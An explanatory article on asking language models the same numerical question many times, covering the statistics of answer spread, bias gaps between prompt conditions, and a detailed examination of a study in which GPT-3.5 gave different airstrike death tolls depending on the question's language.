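# Asking a language model the same numerical question many times: estimating uncertainty and detecting bias

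## What does asking a model the same numerical question many times measure?

Repeated sampling means sending one prompt to a language model many times, each time in a separate conversation, and recording every answer. If the prompt asks for a number, such as how many people died in an airstrike, the answers often differ between conversations. Researchers use the spread of the answers as a measure of uncertainty. To detect bias, they compare the answers to two versions of a prompt that differ only in the language of the question or in a person's name. Both methods need only the model's replies, not its code or training data.

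### Why one prompt yields different numbers

A language model writes text one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a few digits. At each step the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities, and the software draws one token at random according to them. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) gives an example with a vocabulary of three words. After "The dog chased", "cat" has a score of 2.0, "ball" 1.0 and "car" 0.1. Raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each score gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1.11, and dividing these by their sum, 11.22, gives probabilities of 0.659, 0.242 and 0.099. Over a thousand separate completions, "cat" would appear about 659 times and "car" about 99 times.

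The model generates numbers in the same way. After the words "The airstrike killed", it might give 15 the highest probability, 12 and 20 somewhat lower ones, and 51 a small one. The wording before the number also matters, because every token already in the text influences the next (Barolo, 2026, *From Tokens To Agents*). A reply that opens with "Local hospitals reported" may end in a different number from one that opens with "The army stated", even when the prompt is the same. Each reply is therefore one draw from an answer distribution, which is the set of numbers the model gives to that prompt and how often it gives each. A single reply shows very little of this distribution.

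A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature zero the software always takes the most probable token, but commercial services still return different replies to the same question. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces this to how busy the server is. The server processes many users' requests in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the hardware adds rounded numbers. A different order produces slightly different rounding errors, which can change the output.

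The conversations have to be separate because a model's answer also depends on earlier text, so if it has already written "15", that affects its next answer. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) compared asking for one estimate with asking for five in a single reply. One question was how likely it was that a keen birdwatcher drove a long-haul truck and belonged to a birdwatching club. The single estimate was 2%. The five estimates were 0.5, 1, 2, 3 and 5%, which look more like a range built around 2% than five separate attempts at the question, and Jhang warns against treating such numbers as independent samples. Answers from separate calls are much closer to independent. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) paired a model's answers to the same question from separate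 calls and tested whether one answer's deviation from the model's average predicted the other's. The correlations were between −0.010 and +0.032, about what independent draws would produce.

### Ten answers to one question

In an invented example, a researcher asks a model in ten separate conversations how many people were killed in one airstrike, and gets 10, 12, 12, 15, 15, 15, 20, 20, 30 and 51. The mean is 20, and the median, the middle of the sorted list, is 15. The 51 raises the mean but doesn't change the median. It might be the toll of a different, better-known airstrike.

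The standard deviation is the usual measure of spread among individual answers. It is the square root of the variance, which is the sum of the answers' squared distances from their mean, divided by one less than the number of answers. Here the squared distances add up to 1,364. Dividing by nine gives a variance of about 151.6, so the standard deviation is about 12.3. Dividing by ten would, on average, understate the variance of the answer distribution, because the ten answers are only a sample from it. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025), which also repeats each prompt ten times, uses the same correction. With so few answers, a single one can change the result a lot. Removing the 51 cuts the standard deviation by half, to about 6.1.

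The standard error measures how much the mean itself would move if the researcher collected ten fresh answers. It equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of answers, here 12.3 / √10, or about 3.9. The 2025 article *On Using Standard Deviation or Standard Error of the Mean* checks the formula on blood-sugar readings from 36 people with a standard deviation of 30 mg/dl. The formula gives 30 / √36 = 5, and 10,000 replicas of the study gave 5.01.

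With 1,000 answers instead of ten, the standard error would drop to about 0.4, but the standard deviation would stay near 12 because the model's answers would be as scattered as before. Confusing the two therefore matters, and it happens in published work. In *How user language affects conflict fatality estimates in ChatGPT*, Steinert and Kazenwadel (2025) asked about each airstrike 50 times per language. They describe the error bars in their charts as the standard deviation in the text, but as the "standard deviation of the mean", another name for the standard error, in the captions. With 50 answers, the standard deviation is about seven times the standard error.

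### Disagreement, error and gap

Suppose that the airstrike killed eight people. The mean answer, 20, is then 12 too high. This difference between a model's average answer and the true value is the systematic error. Each answer is the sum of the true number, the systematic error and a remainder. For example, the 51 is 8 + 12 + 31, and the 10 is 8 + 12 − 10. Averaging cancels the remainders but doesn't reduce the systematic error, however many answers are included.

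This is also why reporting the result as "20 ± 3.9" is misleading. The 3.9 is the standard error of the model's average answer, but a reader could easily take the range to mean that the death toll probably lies between 16 and 24. The true toll is eight, three standard errors below the average, and all ten answers are too high.

In a blog post, Seryakov, a former particle physicist at CERN, illustrates the point with two bookshop rulers whose centimetres turned out to have different lengths. Measuring a cube repeatedly with one of them shows how steady the hand is, but can't show that the ruler is wrong. Seryakov is mainly concerned with faults in experimental design, but the same limit applies to asking a model the same question repeatedly.

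Both mismatches occur in real models. In *Wisdom Of The (AI) Crowd*, Brenne and Meske (2026) asked three commercial models eight estimation questions, 30 times each. When asked how many units of blood people donate per day (reference answer 40,700), Gemini 2.5 Pro gave answers with a standard deviation of about 10,550, yet their mean was only 433 away from the reference. Claude Sonnet 4.5 estimated an online retailer's average share price in 2024 from earlier years' prices. Its answers had a standard deviation of just 6.6 dollars, but their mean was 41.6 dollars below the true price of 184.63 dollars. Every answer was too low, so averaging did not reduce the error at all.

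Fortuna and Bertalanič measured how much averaging helps, using 2.51 million answers from 15 openly available models to 529 rough-estimation questions. Averaging 30 answers reduced the error by a median of 1.7% compared with a single answer. If the answers had scattered around the true value instead of a wrong one, the reduction would have been 74 to 79%. Most of these models were small and the questions were hard, so the figures may not apply to larger models or easier questions.

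The gap between conditions is the difference between the typical answers under two prompt conditions. A prompt condition is one version of a prompt in a comparison. The table shows how the three quantities can vary separately when the same airstrike question is asked in two languages, A and B. All the numbers are invented.

| Answers in A | Answers in B | True number | Standard deviation in each language | Systematic error | Gap |
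|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the ten answers above | the same ten | 20 | 12.3 | 0 in both | 0 |
| 19, eight times 20, 21 | the same ten | 8 | 0.5 | 12 in both | 0 |
| 19, eight times 20, 21 | 7, eight times 8, 9 | 8 | 0.5 | 12 in A, 0 in B | 12 |

If the question has one true answer, the gap equals the error in A minus the error in B, so a gap of 12 requires an error of at least six in one of the languages. But a model that overstates the toll by 12 in every language shows no gap, so an auditor who looks only at gaps will miss the error. The auditor can compute the gap without knowing the true number, so they can also test questions that have no true answer.

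Estimates of uncertainty similarly require no true value but can miss errors that the model repeats. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) explains the intuition that similar answers across repetitions suggest a reliable answer, while varied ones suggest an uncertain model. But *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that a model that repeats the same wrong answer will pass this consistency check, as in the table's middle row.

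### Which questions are suitable

A suitable question asks for one quantity in one unit. "How many were killed?" is better than "how many casualties were there?", since some replies to the second may include only the dead and others the dead and wounded, and the difference would look like uncertainty. The question should also specify the unit. One of Brenne and Meske's questions concerns the petrol a car uses in its lifetime, with a reference answer of 19,200 litres. That is about 5,070 US gallons, so a few replies in gallons would create a large spread even if every reply gave the same amount of petrol. Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues (2025), in *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, left little room for such ambiguity when they asked models for salary advice. Their prompt specified an annual base salary in US dollars, for a named level and field, in Denver in 2024, and told the model to reply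 with only a dollar value.

To measure systematic error, a researcher also needs a value to compare with. For airstrikes, the documented value is uncertain because Steinert and Kazenwadel drew their cases from a database that relies on international news reports. Answer keys can also contain mistakes, and Fortuna and Bertalanič flagged 5.5% of their questions as possible errors in the key. Salary advice has no correct value, so researchers can measure spread and gaps but not systematic error.

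Finally, the answers should not all be identical. Brenne and Meske first asked for the dates of historical events, the ages of celebrities and countries' income per head. The models reproduced the answers from their training data or looked them up on the web, so the replies were nearly identical. The researchers then switched to rough estimates and to financial questions that withheld the company's name. Identical answers are a problem mainly for research on uncertainty. They can still be informative in an audit for bias, for example if a model always answers 20 in one language and always 8 in another.

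### Why numbers

Many earlier tests for bias asked for a yes or a no, or collected free text. Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (2024), in *What's in a Name?*, asked for prices, salaries and probabilities instead. They explain that comparing free text requires a subjective judgement about which passage is more favourable. Yes-or-no answers avoid that judgement but are coarse. A model may recommend hiring two applicants but suggest a salary 5,000 dollars lower for one of them, and only the salary question would reveal the difference. Salinas and colleagues suspect that an earlier study of CVs found no racial or gender bias partly because it recorded only two possible outcomes.

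Numerical questions still have to be asked repeatedly. In the ten-answer example, the same prompt produced both 10 and 51, so comparing one answer per language could show a gap of 41 where none exists. Salinas and colleagues therefore ran each of their 42 prompts 100 times with each of 40 names, for a total of 168,000 replies.

Sorokovikova and colleagues offer some support for the claim that numerical answers are more sensitive. They first gave models a persona, such as a woman or a refugee, and a multiple-choice test. Scores differed significantly in five of 720 comparisons between personas. When the user had the persona and asked for salary advice, the answers differed significantly in 111 of 400 comparisons. This doesn't isolate the effect of asking for a number, because the task, the role of the persona and the temperature also changed. Another of their experiments counts against the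 idea that yes-or-no answers are too coarse. When asked only whether a user's answer was correct, several models answered yes significantly more often if the user was a woman.

Numerical questions are also useful for comparing a model's answers between languages. Steinert and Kazenwadel point out that numbers are easy to analyze statistically and depend less on the exact translation than scores for a text's tone do. A death toll of 15 is the same in Hebrew and Arabic, whereas a word for "attack" may be harsher in one language than in the other.

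Steinert and Kazenwadel tried several wordings and kept the one that most often produced a number. They also told the model to act as an expert in quantitative military history, because with a more ordinary instruction too many replies contained no exact number. The distribution of answers they recorded is specific to that prompt, and someone who asks about the same airstrike more casually may get a vaguer reply or a different number.

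## How did the method reveal different death tolls in different languages?

Steinert and Kazenwadel tested whether people on opposite sides of a conflict get the same facts from a chatbot. They asked GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model behind ChatGPT at the time, how many people individual airstrikes had killed, putting each question in both the attacker's language and the language of the group under attack. They expected lower numbers in the attacker's language, because governments have reasons to play down the deaths they cause, the groups they attack have reasons to exaggerate them, and a model learns from texts in both languages. They released a small first version of the study as a preprint in July 2023. The *Journal of Peace Research* published a larger version online in November 2024 and in print in July 2025.

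### Two conflicts, four languages

The study covers Israeli airstrikes on Palestinians, with questions in Hebrew and Arabic, and Turkish airstrikes on Kurds, with questions in Turkish and Kurmanji, the most widely spoken form of Kurdish. In each conflict only the government has an air force, so there is little doubt about who carried out an attack. The researchers left out the wars of English-speaking countries because models perform much better in English than in other languages.

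These two conflicts also help test whether the amount of training text affects the death tolls, since models usually have more text in languages with more speakers. In one conflict, the group under attack speaks the larger language, Arabic, which has about 380 million speakers compared with about nine million for Hebrew. In the other, the group under attack speaks the smaller language, Kurmanji Kurdish, which has 15 to 20 million speakers compared with 90 to 100 million for Turkish. If the death tolls are higher in both Arabic and Kurdish, the amount of text can't be the main reason.

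Steinert and Kazenwadel took the airstrikes from the Georeferenced Event Dataset of the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), which records individual violent events down to the date and village. They searched its descriptions of news sources for the word "airstrike" and drew 50 cases at random for each conflict. Because the dataset relies on international news, the sample leaves out attacks that went unreported there. A model is probably even less likely to have good information about those attacks.

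### How the researchers collected the answers

A script ran the whole exchange with GPT-3.5, and each step took place in a new conversation:

1. The researchers wrote a question in English that named the attacker, the date and the place. One asked how many people died in the Turkish airstrike on Midyat on August 8, 2015.
2. GPT-3.5, in the role of a professional translator, translated the question into the target language at temperature zero, to make the translation reproducible. It also translated an instruction to act as an "expert of quantitative military history".
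3. The script sent the translated instruction and question to the model 50 times at a temperature of 0.6. Nothing in these conversations was in English.
4. GPT-3.5 translated the replies into English, and the script saved them.
5. The researchers read the replies and recorded the numbers by hand. Native speakers checked a random sample of questions and answers in each language.

With 50 airstrikes and 50 repeats, this makes 2,500 requests per language and 10,000 in total.

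The script translated each question only once per language. If GPT-3.5 had garbled the name of a Kurdish village, all 50 answers would have been to the same garbled question, and their spread would not have revealed the mistake. Only the native speakers could have caught it, and they checked only a sample of the translations.

The expert role may also affect the answers. Steinert and Kazenwadel assume that it produces numbers similar to those from a longer chat in which a user keeps asking for an exact figure, but they don't report a test of this. The role encourages the model to give a number even when it has little information, so some of the answers are probably closer to guesses than to recalled facts.

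### The gap in both conflicts

On average, GPT-3.5 reported more deaths in Arabic than in Hebrew and more in Kurdish than in Turkish. The table compares the two versions of the study.

| | Preprint (2023) | Journal article (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Airstrikes per conflict | 10 | 50 |
| Repeats per airstrike and language | 10 | 50 |
| Requests in all four languages | 400 | 10,000 |
| Gap between Hebrew and Arabic | 26 ± 9% | 34 ± 11% |
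| Gap between Turkish and Kurdish | 28 ± 12% | 33 ± 12% |

The preprint's abstract combines its two results into a single figure of 27 ± 11%. All these percentages leave out replies that denied the attack or described a different event. Counting such replies as zero deaths would raise the article's gap above 50%.

According to the preprint, the Arabic average was higher than the Hebrew average for eight of the ten Israeli airstrikes and lower for one. For the remaining airstrike, GPT-3.5 gave numbers only in Arabic. Of the ten Turkish airstrikes, seven had higher numbers in Kurdish, two did not fit this pattern, and one had numbers only in Kurdish.

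A sample of ten airstrikes is small enough for accidental patterns to appear. In the preprint, injury counts were slightly higher in Hebrew than in Arabic, and Steinert and Kazenwadel suggested that Hebrew sources might tend to describe the targets of an attack as injured rather than killed. With 50 airstrikes, injury and death counts were both higher in Arabic, so the pattern they had tried to explain was gone. The direction of the gap in deaths did not change in either conflict.

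### What "34%" means

The article describes the death tolls as 34% lower in Hebrew than in Arabic, but the University of Zurich's news item about the study, *User Language Distorts ChatGPT Information on Armed Conflicts*, quotes Steinert as saying that they were 34% higher in Arabic. These claims are different because if the Arabic figure is 100, a Hebrew figure 34% lower is 66, and 100 is about 52% higher than 66.

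The formula, which is in a note at the end of the article, matches neither description:

gap = (1/N) × Σ (Aᵢ − Hᵢ) / ((Aᵢ + Hᵢ) / 2)

Aᵢ is the average death toll in the Arabic answers about airstrike i, and Hᵢ is the average in the Hebrew answers. N is the number of airstrikes for which the model gave death tolls in both languages. For each airstrike, the formula divides the difference between the two averages by their midpoint, then averages the results across all N airstrikes. This measure is called a symmetric percentage difference because swapping the languages changes only its sign.

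Suppose the Arabic answers for one airstrike average 23.4 deaths and the Hebrew answers 16.6. The formula divides the difference, 6.8, by the midpoint, 20, to give 0.34. A value of 0.34 for one airstrike therefore means that the death toll is 41% higher in Arabic than in Hebrew, or 29% lower in Hebrew than in Arabic. Both the article's "34% lower" and the university's "34% higher" are imprecise.

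The symmetric version is still a sensible choice, because ordinary percentages can give contradictory averages. Suppose the model's average is 20 in Arabic and 10 in Hebrew for one airstrike, and the reverse for another. Relative to the Hebrew numbers, the Arabic ones are 100% higher for the first airstrike and 50% lower for the second, so they are 25% higher on average. But relative to the Arabic numbers, the Hebrew ones are also 25% higher on average. The symmetric differences are +0.67 and −0.67, which average zero.

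Another reason Steinert and Kazenwadel give for using the symmetric difference is that outliers distort it less. If the model's average estimate for one airstrike were 30 deaths in Arabic and 1 in Hebrew, the Arabic figure would be 2,900% higher, which would add 58 percentage points to an average over 50 airstrikes. The symmetric difference would be 1.87, or 187%, and would add fewer than four points. It always stays below 2 when both death tolls are positive.

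The conversion to 41% or 29% is exact only for a single airstrike. The formula gives every airstrike the same weight, however many people it killed, so the average can't be used to compare total death tolls. For example, if the model's average answers are 3 deaths in Arabic and 1 in Hebrew for one airstrike, and 100 in Arabic and 110 in Hebrew for another, the average symmetric difference is 0.45, which indicates higher tolls in Arabic. But the total is higher in Hebrew, at 111 deaths compared with 103 in Arabic.

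It's also unclear whether the gap grew between the two versions. The preprint describes its result as the percentage by which the attacker's language differs from the other, but gives no formula. If its 27% means that the lower number was 27% below the higher one, the symmetric difference would be about 31%, and the change of formula would account for more than half of the apparent rise from 27% to 34%.

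### How certain is the gap?

The same note defines the ± values as the standard deviation of the mean, or standard error, across airstrikes. The gap between Hebrew and Arabic is about three standard errors from zero (34 / 11), and the gap between Turkish and Kurdish is nearly as far (33 / 12). Gaps this large would be unusual if each pair of languages tended to produce the same numbers and differed only because of the random choice of airstrikes.

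The article doesn't give N, however. It could be well below 50, since the formula drops any airstrike for which one language produced no death toll. The preprint's figures rest on nine airstrikes per conflict. If the larger study had used 50 airstrikes that varied to the same degree, its standard errors should have shrunk by a factor of about 2.4, from 9 to 4 points and from 12 to 5, but they are 11 and 12. Perhaps many airstrikes dropped out, or the additional ones varied far more than the first ten. A change of formula could also have contributed.

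The missing number of airstrikes, N, affects how consistent the gap appears. If N is 50, a standard error of 11 points implies that the gaps for individual airstrikes have a standard deviation of about 78 points around their average of 34. If their distribution is roughly bell-shaped, a third of the airstrikes would have a higher death toll in Hebrew. If N is nine, the standard deviation is 33 points, and only about 15% would. Steinert and Kazenwadel put a dataset and their query script on Zenodo, a public research archive, and the article refers readers to the journal's website for the full logs. Anyone who needs N has to count the airstrikes in those files.

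The article's text and captions are also inconsistent about whether the error bars for individual airstrikes show the standard deviation or the standard error. For the airstrike with averages of 23.4 and 16.6, if the answers in each language had a standard deviation of 14, bars of ±14 would mostly overlap, and a reader would see no clear difference between the languages. Bars showing the standard error, ±2, would not overlap.

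The captions, which refer to the standard error, are more likely to be right, because the authors also used the standard error for the overall gap. The preprint similarly mislabels the 9 in "26 ± 9%" as a standard deviation. One of the nine airstrikes had a higher death toll in Hebrew, so its value must have been below zero, and the standard deviation could be as low as nine points only if the other eight values were almost identical.

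### Which language was closer to the documented toll?

When the model gives different death tolls in two languages, the wrong one can't be identified from the gap alone. To find the cause, Steinert and Kazenwadel compared the model's numbers with news reports. They searched LexisNexis, a news archive, for the Arabic word for "airstrike" together with the place name, in articles from the day of each attack and the following three days. They machine-translated the articles, read them, and kept only death tolls that clearly belonged to the attack in question, excluding running totals for several attacks.

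The death tolls in the Arabic news agreed with UCDP's counts. GPT-3.5's Arabic answers about the same airstrikes were significantly higher than both. According to the article's introduction, the model's Hebrew and Arabic answers both exceeded the numbers in the Arabic news, but the comparison chart includes only the Arabic answers.

Being lower therefore did not make the Hebrew numbers less accurate. If an airstrike killed eight people and the model's averages are 23.4 in Arabic and 16.6 in Hebrew, both are far too high, but the Hebrew one is closer. This complicates one of the paper's conclusions, that citizens of countries that carry out airstrikes may underestimate the human toll if they rely on a language model. An Israeli user who received a number from GPT-3.5 would, on average, have overestimated the toll. The conclusion fits better for users who were told that the attack never happened.

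UCDP's counts are uncertain. *The underreported death toll of wars* (2024), which uses experts' judgements to reassess such counts, lists UCDP's rules for recording deaths. About 76% of events have only one estimate from a trusted source. When trusted sources disagree about a single attack, UCDP's best estimate is the lower credible one. Some of the documented tolls may therefore be too low, which would make GPT-3.5's error look larger than it was. The agreement between UCDP and the Arabic news is also not fully independent confirmation, since both depend on what journalists could find out, and some of their reports may come from the same sources.

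### Why the model's numbers were too high

In the preprint, Steinert and Kazenwadel attributed the gap mainly to differences between the media in each language, which the model had absorbed from its training data. They changed their explanation after the news comparison showed that Arabic news didn't contain higher death tolls than the international reports behind UCDP's counts. If exaggerated Arabic reporting had been the main cause, the tolls in Arabic news should have been higher.

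The article argues instead that GPT-3.5 failed to connect an attack with its own death toll. Language models tend to favour words that often occur together in their training data, and they are poor at recalling facts that rarely appear there. A question about a little-known airstrike on a refugee camp in Gaza may therefore produce the death toll of a more famous attack, or a total for a series of attacks. Attacks become famous partly because they kill many people, so these wrong numbers tend to be too high. Different attacks are famous in different languages. Arabic texts probably cover the deadliest Israeli airstrikes in more detail than Hebrew texts do, so the model is less likely to give one of their high death tolls by mistake when asked in Hebrew.

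Some of the Turkish replies clearly described the wrong event. When asked about Turkish airstrikes on Kurds, GPT-3.5 frequently reported 13 dead Turkish soldiers in a cave. This refers to the killing of 13 Turkish captives in February 2021 by the PKK, the Kurdish armed group that Turkey is fighting. Steinert and Kazenwadel could recognise these replies and exclude them from the averages. A reply that gave the death toll of another airstrike would have been much harder to recognise, because it would look like any other number.

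*High-Risk Memories?* (2026), an audit of older chatbots' answers about Second World War atrocities in Ukraine, similarly found that the chatbots were less accurate about less prominent events, answering general questions about the Holocaust better than questions about specific episodes. Asked how many Jews were murdered at Babyn Yar in September 1941, ChatGPT gave a range of 30,000 to 60,000, while the established number is around 33,000. Answers about atrocities against Ukrainians tended to be the least accurate, and none of ChatGPT's answers about them in Ukrainian, the victims' own language, were fully correct.

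The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. Steinert and Kazenwadel don't report tracing the inflated numbers to particular famous attacks. LexisNexis has no Hebrew or Kurdish news, so they couldn't compare the media on the two sides of either conflict. They found a Turkish news report with a death toll for only one of the 50 airstrikes, in Sinjar in August 2018. It reported one death, while UCDP recorded five. This suggests that Turkish media rarely report such deaths, which could explain why the model so often gave no number in Turkish. It can't explain why the numbers the model did give were lower in Turkish than in Kurdish. The Arabic comparison covers only news articles, but GPT-3.5 was also trained on social media and blogs, where death tolls may be more exaggerated.

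The questions may have caused some of the confusion, because they gave the model only the attacker, the date and the place. The researchers used details such as the time of day and the identity of the victims to match news reports to the right attack. If several airstrikes hit the same camp on one day, a higher number might have been the correct toll of another strike, or of all of them together.

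Steinert and Kazenwadel caution against generalising from their results. They studied only two conflicts and one type of violence. They also chose conflicts in which language divides the two sides unusually clearly, which made a gap especially likely. They asked about arrests too, but the model gave too few numbers to analyse.

### Do newer models show the same gap?

For the article, the researchers repeated a simplified version of the study with GPT-4, using ten of the airstrikes from each conflict. The average death tolls were again higher in Arabic and Kurdish, though the article's text doesn't give the size of the difference. GPT-4 gave exact numbers less often, perhaps because OpenAI had trained it to avoid stating uncertain facts. The authors call the result tentative.

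Nobody appears to have repeated the airstrike study on current models. The closest recent work is a Policy Genome study, reported by Euronews (2026), that put seven questions about Russian propaganda claims to six chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek. One question was whether the Bucha massacre was staged. The language of the question still affected how likely the answers were to contain disinformation, but the questions were about whether claims are true, so the results don't show whether death tolls differ between languages.

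Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested six chatbots, among them GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 2,100 questions about same-day BBC News reports, including reports from its Arabic and Turkish services. The best systems answered more than 90% of the multiple-choice questions correctly. These chatbots could search the web, whereas GPT-3.5 had answered the airstrike questions from its training alone. If their answers differ between languages, the cause could therefore be different. In one error described in Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI*, a BBC Hindi article put the share of Indians among the world's merchant sailors at 7%, but a chatbot answered 10% after finding an English-language industry website that gave 10 to 12%. If chatbots looked up airstrikes in the same way, their Hebrew and Arabic answers might agree more often because both came from the same English page, even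 if its number was wrong.

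## How is a spread of answers turned into an uncertainty estimate?

The airstrike study reduced each set of 50 answers to an average. An uncertainty estimate also needs a measure of how far apart the answers are. The table shows the common measures for the ten invented answers from the first section: 10, 12, 12, 15, 15, 15, 20, 20, 30 and 51. In the formulas, xᵢ is one answer, n is the number of answers and pₖ is the share of answers that give the number k.

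| Summary | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | √(Σ(xᵢ − mean)² / (n − 1)) | 12.3 deaths |
| Coefficient of variation | standard deviation / mean | 0.62 |
| Median absolute deviation | median distance of the answers from their median | 4 deaths |
| Interquartile range | 75th percentile − 25th percentile | 8 deaths |
| Spread of logarithms | standard deviation of ln xᵢ | 0.49, or a factor of 1.6 |
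| Share of the most common answer | largest pₖ | 0.3 |
| Entropy | −Σ pₖ ln pₖ | 1.70 |

### Measuring the distance between answers

The standard deviation has the same unit as the answers, which makes it easy to read. *SafeLLM4SE* (2026), a framework for evaluating software tools built on language models, recommends it as the default measure of how much results vary between runs. But a standard deviation of 12 deaths means strong disagreement about a toll of 20 and almost none about a toll of 20,000. The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation divided by the mean, so researchers can use it to compare questions of different sizes. It only makes sense for quantities with a true zero, such as deaths or prices. Answers of 1, 2 and 3 °C have a coefficient of variation of 0.5, but the same temperatures in Fahrenheit (33.8, 35.6 and 37.4) have one of 0.05.

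Outliers distort both measures. *Statistically Supported LLM Ingredient and Recipe Data Collection in Computational Nutrition* (Izzard, Eshkiki and Caraffini, 2026) uses repeated questions to fill a food database. In its example, a model's answers for the protein in 100 grams of chicken breast are 31, 29, 32, 30 and 280 grams. The mean is 80.4 and the standard deviation about 112, although four of the five answers lie within three grams of each other. The median absolute deviation avoids this distortion because it is the median of the answers' distances from their own median. Here the median answer is 31, the distances are 0, 2, 1, 1 and 249, and their median is 1. It would still be 1 if the 280 were 28,000. Izzard and colleagues multiply the median absolute deviation by 1.4826, which makes it comparable to a standard deviation if the answers are normally distributed, and divide by the median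 answer. This gives a robust coefficient of variation, here 0.048.

Language models often repeat the same number, which can make the median absolute deviation useless because it is zero whenever more than half of the answers are identical. If six answers were 15 and four were 200, for example, the deviation would be zero, and the confidence score that Izzard and colleagues use, 1 / (1 + robust coefficient of variation), would be 1, the highest possible value.

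The interquartile range is the width of the middle half of the answers. *SafeLLM4SE* recommends it for strongly skewed results. *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* (Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2026) divides it by the median to compare spreads for small and large numbers. For the ten answers, the 25th and 75th percentiles are 12 and 20, so the range is 8. Some software interpolates between answers and gives 7.25 instead.

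The interquartile range ignores the top and bottom quarters of the answers, so changing the 51 to 5,100 would not affect it. This is useful if the 51 is a copying error, but a drawback if the model really does give one user in ten a far higher toll. A wider range, such as the 5th to the 95th percentile, would include such answers more often, but ten answers are too few to estimate it.

For quantities that span orders of magnitude, ratios are more informative than differences. Suppose a model is asked for a death toll several times and answers 100, 1,000 and 10,000. The mean is 3,700 and the standard deviation is about 5,500, so the range within one standard deviation of the mean includes negative death tolls. The base-10 logarithms of the answers are 2, 3 and 4, with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1. Converted back, these give a typical answer of 1,000 and a spread of a factor of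 10 in either direction. Ratios may also fit how language models handle numbers. Fortuna and Bertalanič cite research showing that models represent numbers internally on a compressed scale.

Logarithms have two disadvantages for death tolls. A disagreement between 1 and 2 deaths counts as much as one between 1,000 and 2,000, and zero has no logarithm. Some researchers add one to every answer so that zeros can be included, but this changes the distances between small numbers, so that the step from 0 to 1 counts as much as the step from 1 to 3.

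### Counting how often answers agree

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of answers that match the most common one. *LLMs as Implicit Imputers* (2026) uses this share as a confidence score. The measure works best when there are few possible answers. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) reports it for 19 model configurations that rated moral responsibility in healthcare cases, ten times per condition. The median share was between 63% and 84%, depending on the question.

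Some of that variation comes from the rating scales, because random answers match more often on a five-point scale than on a seven-point one. Izzard and colleagues correct for this with the formula (p − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k), where p is the share and k the number of options. The questions with the least agreement had a share of 68% on the five-point scale and 63% on the seven-point scale. The correction turns these into 0.60 and 0.57, which are closer together.

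The share of the most common answer can mislead badly when a numerical question has no fixed list of options, because it ignores how far apart the answers are. The share is 0.2 whether a model answers 148, 149, 150, 151 and 152 or 5, 50, 500, 5,000 and 50,000.

Entropy uses the frequencies of all the answers. It is zero if they are all identical and reaches its maximum, ln n, if they are all different. Among the ten answers, one number has a share of 0.3, two have 0.2 and three have 0.1:

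H = −(0.3 ln 0.3 + 2 × 0.2 ln 0.2 + 3 × 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.36 + 0.64 + 0.69 = 1.70 (before rounding the terms)

Raising e to this power gives 5.5, so the answers are as varied as if the model chose evenly among five or six numbers.

Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Hesitate*, call the entropy of a model's final answers "answer instability". They sample five replies at a temperature of 0.7, extract the final answer from each, and convert numbers to a common format so that 26 and 26.00 count as the same. With five answers, entropy can take only seven values, one for each way of dividing them into groups of identical answers. They argue that this is enough for their purpose because the most useful distinction is between full agreement and any disagreement.

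A more serious limitation of entropy for numerical questions is that it ignores the distance between answers. If half of the answers are 100 and half are 101, the entropy is ln 2, or about 0.69. It is the same if half are 100 and half are 10,000, because the formula uses only the frequency of each answer. The standard deviation of ten such answers would be about 0.5 in the first case and 5,200 in the second.

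It helps to group similar answers before calculating the entropy, as researchers already do for text with a measure called semantic entropy. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) explains that a common rule puts two replies in the same group if each implies the other. This rule would group "15 people died" with "the strike killed 15", but it would separate exactly 100 deaths from exactly 101, so numerical answers need to be grouped using a tolerance instead.

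One possible rule starts with the lowest answer and groups it with every answer up to 20% higher, then starts a new group at the next answer. The ten answers form the groups {10, 12, 12}, {15, 15, 15}, {20, 20}, {30} and {51}, and the entropy falls from 1.70 to 1.50. If the tolerance is 50% instead of 20%, the entropy falls to 0.90. Because the tolerance affects the entropy this much, researchers should fix it before they see the answers and use the same one for every prompt.

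Grouping removes small differences between answers, but entropy still doesn't reflect the size of larger ones. In the example, replacing the 51 with 5,100 would leave the entropy unchanged at either tolerance. Entropy is therefore better for finding out whether a model gives one answer or several, while the standard deviation or a percentile range is better for finding out how much the answers differ.

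### Round numbers and two peaks

Rounding can make the spread of answers too small or too large to reflect a model's uncertainty. A model that is uncertain whether an airstrike killed 140 or 160 people might answer 150 every time, and all the measures above would then show perfect agreement. The spread would be too large if a model switched between 100 and 200 when it was uncertain only whether the toll was slightly above or below 150.

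Models also favour some numbers for reasons unrelated to any fact. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) examines which numbers models choose when they can pick freely from a range. Base models, which have learned only to continue text, picked multiples of five somewhat more often than chance. Models trained further to follow instructions picked them less often and almost never picked multiples of ten. Estimating a death toll is a different task and may well produce the opposite pattern, so researchers should check the last digits of the answers they collect. If nearly all end in 0 or 5, a standard deviation of 2 mostly reflects rounding.

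Distributions with two peaks are harder to summarise. Suppose half of the replies give 15 deaths, the toll of one airstrike, and half give 300, the toll of the whole campaign. The mean is 157.5, which the model never gave. The median is no better, because in an odd-numbered sample with a nearly even split, changing one reply can move it from 15 to 300. Steinert and Kazenwadel suspected that GPT-3.5's answers mixed up events in this way.

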